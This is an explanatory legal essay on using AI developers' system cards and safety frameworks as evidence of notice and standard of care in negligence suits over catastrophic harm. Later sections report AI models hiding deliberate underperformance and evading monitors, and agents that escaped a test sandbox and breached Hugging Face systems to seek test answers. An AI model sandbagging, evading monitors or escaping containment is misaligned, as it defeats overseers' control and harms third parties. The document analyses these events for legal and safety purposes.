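# AI developers' own risk assessments and safety frameworks as evidence in negligence suits over catastrophic harm

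## How negligence law uses what a defendant knew and promised

Under negligence law, a part of tort law, a person or company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm this causes to others. In the United States, state judges make most of this law, so its details differ among states. It applies to AI developers much as it applies to drivers and shipowners. Unlike most defendants, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish their own accounts of how their products might contribute to a disaster. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards, published with the model. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In some of these documents, developers discuss whether a model could help someone make a biological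 weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If that happened and the victims sued, their lawyers would want the jury to read the documents, and the developer's lawyers might too. No court appears to have ruled on what such documents prove in a case about a catastrophe caused by AI, so a court would start from the general law of negligence and evidence.

### The elements of a negligence claim

A plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each to the civil standard of more likely true than not. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) applies these elements to the people who build AI. A defendant's knowledge matters to most of the elements.

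Duty is the obligation to take care towards the injured person. Courts now define it so broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, that defendants seldom contest it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Harm is foreseeable when a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that general kind. However, a defendant normally has no duty to stop other people from doing harm, unless it has a special relationship such as custody or has itself increased the danger. A developer would probably argue that it had no duty to stop a terrorist who used its model. US states have split on much the same question about gun manufacturers, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could split over AI developers too.

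A promise can create a duty where none existed. Someone who takes on a protective task without having to, which lawyers call a voluntary undertaking, must carry it out with care. Announcing a safety programme is usually not enough. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reports that courts typically require proof that somebody relied on the undertaking or that it increased the risk.

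Breach is conduct that falls short of the standard of care, which in most cases is the conduct of a reasonably careful person in the same circumstances. The test is objective. According to Choi, a hobbyist and a paid expert who build a model must meet the same standard, which expects them to know techniques in common use but not to adopt cutting-edge research. But the circumstances include what the defendant had been told. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the 1837 English case that usually introduces American law students to the reasonable person, a man's neighbours repeatedly warned him that his hay might catch fire. The hay ignited by itself, the fire damaged nearby buildings, and he had to pay. The warnings had given him notice, meaning that he knew or should have known about the danger before the harm, and his sincere disagreement with them was no defence. A developer that identified a danger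 in its own risk assessment would have difficulty denying that it had notice.

Causation has a factual and a legal part. The factual part requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In an attack with AI help, this depends on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task beyond what is available without it. The claim fails if the attacker would have succeeded with a search engine and a textbook, or if the safeguard the developer omitted would not have stopped the attack. The legal part, proximate cause, excludes injuries that are too remote from the carelessness or too unexpected. A criminal's act can break the causal chain between defendant and victim, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which only misuse the defendant could not have foreseen does so. They add that the companies' own acknowledgement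 of possible misuse will tend to support a finding that it was foreseeable. The precise manner of the injury does not have to be foreseeable.

Negligence also requires damage, meaning an actual injury, so a developer that broke every promise in its safety framework but hurt nobody would owe nothing in negligence. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Purely financial loss, such as a business's lost profits, often does not, although a minority of courts allow it and data-breach cases have become an exception. Victims of a biological attack would therefore meet this requirement more easily than many victims of a cyberattack. Once a plaintiff has proved negligence, the defendant's knowledge can also affect the amount awarded, because punitive damages usually require that the defendant consciously disregarded a known danger.

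### How courts judge breach

"Reasonable care" gives juries little guidance, so courts have developed more definite tests. The best known comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Its attendant left at five in the afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, after men from a tug had carelessly readjusted its mooring lines, the *Anna C* and five other barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault for leaving it unattended.

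Judge Learned Hand could find no general rule in the earlier cases. The owner's duty, he wrote, was a function of three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Few precautions remove a danger altogether, so a more exact test compares the burden of the precaution with the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. If the precaution would cut the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the test becomes B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

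Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that short January days and wartime traffic made careless handling of the lines likely. He weighed this against the attendant's freedom, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and the owner lost a third of its damages for the sinking. Notice affects both P and L. P is the probability a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, so an owner who has read a storm warning has to estimate it higher than one with no reason to expect wind. For a catastrophe, L is so large that even a small P can justify an expensive precaution, and much of the argument will be about whether anybody could have estimated P at all.

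Custom, meaning what others in the same industry usually do, is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. Lawyers trace this rule to another of Hand's shipping cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather had been fair when the tugs passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater. But radio bulletins from Arlington had forecast rising winds, and the master of another tow, who had learned the substance of one, put in at the breakwater, followed by three more tows. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* got no such report because their radios, private sets that the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised, were not working.

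The owner could point out that only one line routinely equipped its tugs with radios. Hand replied, in the opinion reprinted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that a reliable set cost little. Courts must decide what care requires, he wrote, and some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect of them is no excuse. This passage went further than the case needed, because Hand also found that there was no custom about radios at all. Some tugs had them and some did not, so he could say simply that those who had thought the device necessary were right and the others "too slack". This narrower ground may be more useful in an industry where some developers adopt a safeguard and others do not. The case also shows how far "should have known" can reach. Nobody had to prove that the tugs' masters knew of the coming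 gale, because the fault lay in going without a cheap means of finding out.

Doctors and lawyers are the main exception to Hand's rule. Courts judge them by the established practice of their profession, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought has taken due care. Choi thinks this customary standard is arguably the better fit for AI developers while their methods are changing so fast. If a court agreed, common practice among developers would count for far more than it did among tugboat owners. One obstacle, according to Hurwitz and Lu, is that the professional standard mostly applies to licensed and self-regulating occupations, and computer science is not one.

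A legislature can also decide in advance what counts as breach. Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking certain safety statutes is a breach, or raises a presumption of one, without any weighing of costs. The statute must be meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Laws that require headlights at night are the standard example. The rule did not apply in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. New York's highest court refused to infer careless treatment from the missing licence because the two had no logical connection. A defendant can comply with a statute and still be negligent, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

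A company's own safety framework is not a statute, so breaching it is not negligence per se merely because the company wrote it down. In a survey of 107 reported decisions, Hurwitz and Lu give the example of *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), in which a federal court in Michigan counted the breach of a condition in a government permit towards negligence per se, but treated the industry's code and the utility's internal standards only as evidence. They disclose that they revised that part of their paper from a first draft by ChatGPT, so its case citations are worth checking against the opinions.

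### How a company's document reaches a jury

A judge has to admit a system card into evidence before a jury can consider it. Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. State courts apply their own rules, which often use nearly the same wording.

A plaintiff can use a developer's published system card against the developer, along with an engineer's internal message about a test the card describes, despite the rule against hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. A system card offered for that purpose would be hearsay, but Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements. The exemption includes statements by people the party authorised to speak on the subject, and statements its employees made, while employed, on matters within their jobs.

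The developer cannot use this route to prove its diligence with its own system card. It needs another ground, such as the exception for routine business records, which the plaintiff can defeat by showing that the circumstances in which the developer prepared the card make it untrustworthy. The developer can also offer the card for a purpose other than proving that its contents are true, such as showing that customers received a warning. Rule 106 gives the developer some protection. If the plaintiff reads out one sentence about bioweapons, the developer may insist that the jury hear at the same time anything else that in fairness belongs with it, such as a caveat in the next paragraph, even over a hearsay objection.

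In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended the part of Rule 801 on witnesses' earlier statements, effective December 1. The change affects witnesses from outside the company; the rule on an opposing party's statements is unchanged. Under the old rule, an earlier statement that contradicted a witness's testimony could be used as proof that the statement was true only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a hearing or deposition. The amendment allows this use of any inconsistent earlier statement, as long as the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about it. If an outside evaluator told colleagues that a model was dangerous but testifies that it was safe, the amended rule allows the earlier remark to be used as evidence that the model was dangerous.

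Rule 401 sets a low bar for relevance, since evidence need only have any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The defendant has a stronger argument under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" means that evidence is admitted when the two are close. In a suit over a mass-casualty attack, a developer might argue that pages about hypothetical deaths would inflame the jurors, or that jurors would mistake the company's internal rules for law. Hurwitz and Lu found that judges often worry that jurors will mistake technical standards for law. Rule 105 provides a remedy short of exclusion. When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not for another, the judge must, on request, restrict it to its proper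 purpose and instruct the jury accordingly.

Rule 407 bars a plaintiff from using a defendant's later safety measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning, if those measures would have made the earlier injury less likely. The rule is meant to keep defendants from hesitating to make something safer for fear that a jury will treat the change as an admission of fault. The plaintiff may still use the measures for other purposes, such as impeaching a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, showing that a precaution was feasible. According to the treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the bar extends to changes in company rules but generally not to reviews and studies after an accident. It would therefore cover a developer's tightening of its safety framework after an attack, but probably not the developer's investigation of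 the attack.

The bar on evidence of remedial measures applies only to measures taken after the injury, so it does not cover system cards and frameworks that a developer published before the harm. A note to the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) records that the 1997 amendment to the federal rule clarified this timing. By the same reasoning, the bar would not exclude evidence of a safeguard that the developer added after one attack if the suit was about a later one. In Texas, under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser of a defect in its product is admissible against the manufacturer to prove the defect. Whether a system card could be such a notice is open to argument, since a model's ability to explain virology is not obviously a defect.

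### Knowledge, the standard and the shortfall

Admitting a document into evidence only allows the jury to see it. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts' reactions to a standard often depend on what the party offering it is trying to prove. A plaintiff might use a developer's document to prove that the developer knew of the danger, what care required, or that the developer failed to take that care.

A system card in which a developer reports that its model gave novices real help with a dangerous procedure is strong evidence that the developer knew of the risk. It says little about what a careful developer would have done next, which might have been to withhold the model, filter its answers, or release it because the benefits were larger. The date of the evidence also matters. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court would not accept a 1975 technical standard, by itself, as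 proof of what was widely known in 1974. Awareness of a risk can still help a claim proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he grew dependent on a chatbot. According to Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, the court let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers were aware of the product's risks. The court did not decide whether she could prove her allegations.

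A safety framework is better evidence of what reasonable care required. Suppose a developer's framework sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and says the developer will not release a model above it without a particular filter. A plaintiff can argue that the filter was feasible and that the developer itself thought the danger justified the expense, which bears on B, the burden of precautions, in Hand's formula. But a company may promise more or less than reasonable care demands, and under *The T.J. Hooper* the court decides what care required in either case. The framework also does not prove that the model at issue had crossed the threshold, or that the developer knew it had.

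Evidence that the developer fell short of its framework will usually have to come from other sources, such as server logs, emails or testimony. If the logs show that a filter promised in the framework was off on the day of the attack, the plaintiff has proved a departure from the framework. That departure is a breach of duty only if reasonable care required the filter or something at least as protective. A developer could therefore break a framework that went beyond reasonable care without being negligent. It could also be liable despite following its framework if its own tests had shown the framework to be too weak.

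## What developers have said about biological and cyber risk, and what they have promised

A lawsuit over a system card would depend on the card's wording. A developer that says its model can help a novice make a weapon has conceded something about its product, while one that says it could not rule this out has conceded only that its tests were inconclusive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published both kinds of statement since 2025. The early statements mostly left the question open, but several from 2026 do not.

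### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stricter set of protections meant to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. The company had run trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and had experts probe it for dangerous answers. Anthropic concluded in the model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the degree of uplift that ASL-3 is designed to guard against.

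Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model had not needed the Level 3 standard, but that the company had started work on it because it believed its next models faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". A plaintiff could cite this statement to show that Anthropic was aware of the risk before the new model's release, and Anthropic could cite it to show that it prepared a precaution before it was sure of needing one.

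OpenAI reached a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met that definition. Fortune (2025) reported the rating without this caveat, saying that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. It added that, according to OpenAI's framework, biological or chemical terrorist attacks could become more likely and more frequent. A lawyer who quoted Fortune instead of the system card would overstate what OpenAI admitted. OpenAI later took the same cautious position on GPT-5.

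Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its risk thresholds critical capability levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one to warn that a model is getting close. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

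Anthropic's language became firmer in 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it wrote that models of this class posed "a substantial risk of uplift" to malicious users. In August it wrote that Fable 5 "can now outperform experts" on some highly complex biological tasks, and said it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Claude Opus 5. In the system card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model had CB-1 capabilities, meaning it "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

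The CB-1 finding would help a plaintiff more than anything Anthropic published in 2025, but it concerns what the model is capable of rather than what a stranger with an ordinary account can get out of it. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". If a safeguard failed and an attack followed, the plaintiff could cite this statement as evidence that the public release depended on the safeguards.

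### What the biology tests measured

OpenAI has continued to use precautionary language about biological risk, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, help explain why. The High threshold concerns help for novices, but the four tests described for it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare the model's answers with those of scientists. The largest test had 322 questions about laboratory problems with viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had put such questions to 36 virology experts, who scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI set its cutoff at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

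Astra also beat the mark on a test of mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, scoring 48.44% against a mark of 36.4% that OpenAI derived from 12 experts with PhDs. It fell below the mark on mistakes in published procedures, with 41.36% against 54%. On the remaining test, which covered knowledge that scientists normally pick up only by working in the field, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the experts' 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a model trained to refuse may be able to answer more questions than it does, and the score rose to 90%. With that adjustment, Astra beat the mark on three of the four tests. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and said that further studies of people doing real laboratory work might change this conclusion.

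None of these four tests compared people who attempted a task with the model to people who attempted it without. OpenAI says it also draws on earlier laboratory studies of uplift, but the four scores measure knowledge. A high score on a virology quiz is therefore only indirect evidence of the uplift that a plaintiff would have to show to prove causation. OpenAI also could not safely treat the scores as a ceiling on the model's abilities. It warns in the same card that its evaluations are a lower bound, since better prompting or further training could bring out abilities that the tests missed.

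In an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic came closer to measuring how much a model helps its users. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 working days.

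These are estimates of uplift by people who had seen the results, rather than measurements against a group working unaided. The participants may have underrated what they could have done with a search engine. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as highly capable of reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new. A plaintiff would quote the 15 days, while a defendant would quote the low feasibility scores. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

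Outside testers can also leave a dated record of what a developer learned before a release. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on October 26, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability "rather than a distinct step change". OpenAI's layered safeguards include the model's own training to refuse and separate classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. SecureBio's more important finding was that, with the classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on November 17, four days after receiving the final report.

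This sequence would probably help OpenAI in court, since the company found a weakness and corrected it before the public could use the model. If it had released the model unchanged, the same report would have proved that it knew of a specific gap in one of its safeguards. That is usually more damaging than knowing in general that a model might help a terrorist, because the defendant knew what it needed to fix.

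### Cyberattacks

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and it again called the rating a precaution. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected organisations. OpenAI's assessments changed quickly later in the year. It wrote that the GPT-5.6 models "do not reach" its highest level, Critical, because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets on their own. While preparing its next model, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model "meets our Critical threshold".

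OpenAI repeated the exact definition of this threshold shortly before the release. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. "Hardened" means that the owner has added strong defences.

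OpenAI's evidence for the rating included trials on real software in a laboratory. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into a widely used web browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also found and exploited an unknown flaw in the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI says it promptly reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

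The outside security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results appear in the same system card. Irregular's findings would be OpenAI's best support if it argued in court that it had rated Astra too high. The law would allow that argument because a party's earlier statement is evidence against it, not a binding concession. A jury might still wonder why OpenAI wrote "meets" when it had previously used the wording "cannot rule out".

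The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later produced a clearer comparison between models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models had to find one and exploit it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time.

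The test therefore compared the model with an older one, not with human hackers working alone. The sharp rise in ability between model generations suggests that an unskilled attacker might now achieve far more, but the test does not measure how much more. AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect performance with them on. It published the results on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The publication could help prove notice in a suit over an attack in 2027. For an attack in November 2026, a plaintiff would need evidence that OpenAI had learned of the results before publication.

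EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra kept its predecessor's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations the company used to reach a rating from "additional informational assessments". If an alarming result fell into the second group, a plaintiff could ask why.

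Some of the most useful passages for a plaintiff may be about safeguards. OpenAI uses a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out while it works. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that this monitoring was less dependable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and could sometimes get past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions overall. If an agent running on Astra later caused damage that the monitor missed, OpenAI could not easily claim that the failure surprised it.

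### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three connect test results to decisions in roughly the same way. One example is the cyber assessment of GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI describes it.

The developer begins by identifying a threat, meaning a specific way a model might contribute to severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI considered both criminals who misuse the model and harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. It described three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For biology it developed three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but it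 keeps the details confidential because they might help an attacker.

Next the developer sets a capability threshold, such as the definition of Critical, and chooses tests that indicate whether a model has reached it. Because the threshold is defined in words, the developer also has to decide what mark on each test corresponds to it. For three of the four tests it now uses for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI wrote that setting a mark was "difficult", and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell below the mark on all four. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's close decisions about thresholds are likewise "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. A court deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold would face the same difficulty, and expert witnesses could disagree about where the mark should be as well as what the model scored.

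If the model crosses the threshold, or the developer chooses to assume it has, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added monitors that can interrupt it, and strengthened its programme for giving trusted security professionals wider access. Its framework also required protections inside the company, so OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model and paused non-compliant internal work until it met the requirements.

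At OpenAI, staff prepare an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides whether the model can launch. The company then publishes a system card with only a summary of the report, leaving out details that might help attackers. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers would ask for the full report during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. They would also want to know what the Safety Advisory Group had read and whether anyone had objected.

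### Promises, exceptions and amendments

The frameworks differ most in how firmly they commit the company. The version of Anthropic's policy that applied to Claude Opus 4 contained an unusually strict rule. As Anthropic explained in May 2025, "we are required to implement" the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as precautionary, but its own policy seems to have required the step because the company could not rule out the relevant uplift. A plaintiff would call the rule a promise. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, alleges that the company had already changed an earlier commitment before that release.

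In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a third version of the policy. The new version separates the measures Anthropic says it will take whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic presents as public targets rather than firm commitments. These changes make it harder to accuse the company of breaking its word. A plaintiff could still show the jury the industry recommendations as evidence of what Anthropic thinks safety requires, but could no longer describe all of them as things Anthropic had promised to do on its own.

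When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

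Both sides could use this clause. The word "may" leaves OpenAI free to keep its requirements as they are, and a defendant that had relaxed them could point out that it had warned in advance that it might. But the conditions are specific enough to check. A court could easily establish whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged an adjustment, though it would need experts to assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk. A developer that defended lowering its safeguards on the ground that a rival had none would be making much the same argument as the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, and its own framework would show that it had thought the higher level of protection feasible.

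Google DeepMind made a similar but broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework. It presented its protective measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry and noted that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. This is closer to a statement of intent than to a promise. A plaintiff who relied on it would first have to show that Google DeepMind had committed to the measure in question.

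All three companies revise their frameworks, and a revision can remove a danger as well as add one. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered the risk that a model might become persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their interests. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a category because, according to OpenAI, it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of the company's thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how it reviews and redacts the reports. A company may have good reasons for moving a threshold, such as a better understanding of what limits an attacker. But if it moved one shortly before releasing a model that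 would have crossed the old one, a plaintiff would suggest that it did so to allow the release.

The companies have also begun to keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise refers to a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's statement could help it argue that it did more than the law required. A plaintiff could also use the statement to locate precautions that the company took although no statute required them.

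System cards change after publication as well. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three separate days. On September 9 it added a caution to the section on the model's behaviour, saying that finding no failures of a given kind in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". On September 22 it corrected some health-related scores from a wrongly configured test. Neither change altered the cyber or biology ratings. But a customer who read the card on September 4 would not have seen the caution, so OpenAI could not cite it as a warning to that customer. The parties would have to establish which version of each disputed sentence was online on the relevant day.

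## The case that the documents prove notice and set the standard

Once the parties agree which version of a document was online, a plaintiff can use it to show which risks the developer foresaw and which precautions it promised. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can break into well-defended networks. The developer publishes the result, lists an attack on critical infrastructure among the disasters it fears, and promises a monitor that will stop users from attempting one. A year later the monitor is off, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a city's water supply. Given what it published, the developer would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the monitor was an unreasonable precaution to expect. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and some scholars now make similar arguments, although the lawsuits filed so far mostly concern smaller harms.

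### Why the argument is strong

Under the American Law Institute's Restatements, influential summaries of US common law, a jury judges a defendant's conduct in light of the circumstances, including any exceptional knowledge the defendant had. A developer that has spent months measuring a model's hacking ability therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a typical software company would have known nothing about that ability.

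The developer's knowledge of the risk also makes it harder to avoid liability by blaming the criminal who misused the model. Under section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts, a third party's crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A landlord who leaves the locks broken in a building with a history of burglaries cannot claim that the next burglary was unforeseeable. A developer that promises to run a monitor because criminals might misuse its model, and then leaves the monitor off, is in a similar position, although courts may disagree about how specific its knowledge of the risk had to be.

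Learned Hand's formula helps explain the rest of the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter costs $20 million a year and halves the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It lowers the expected loss by

(0.0001 − 0.00005) × $1 trillion = $50 million a year

The expected harm is greater than the cost of the filter, so leaving it out would be negligent. Real probabilities are hard to estimate, but the plaintiff can argue that the developer has already weighed the cost against the risk. A company that commits $20 million to a filter appears to believe that the filter is worth at least that much.

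That inference has a gap, because companies also adopt safeguards to reassure customers, satisfy regulators and protect their reputations, so part of the $20 million may have bought something other than safety. A promise that covers every model above some threshold may also be sensible for most of them but wasteful for one. The promise is still good evidence that the filter was affordable.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

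The first large test of these ideas concerns an attack in July 2026, during OpenAI's own experiments. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and thinks they were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged much of this in a report on August 26. OpenAI said the models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The basic events are therefore largely undisputed, but the parties disagree about whether OpenAI should have expected and prevented them.

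The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on November 16, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were capable hackers that might act destructively or deceptively to finish a task. The state also alleges that OpenAI put safeguards on its public models but deliberately omitted or removed them during experiments, which it ran in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

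The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The difference between ignoring and missing would matter in a suit for damages, because staff who ignored a sign knew of the danger, which could support punitive damages, while staff who missed one might only have been careless, like the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, who was at fault for going without working radios. By the state's account, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This makes it less likely that OpenAI ignored the attack itself, but it raises the question of why nobody was watching closely enough to notice hundreds of agents.

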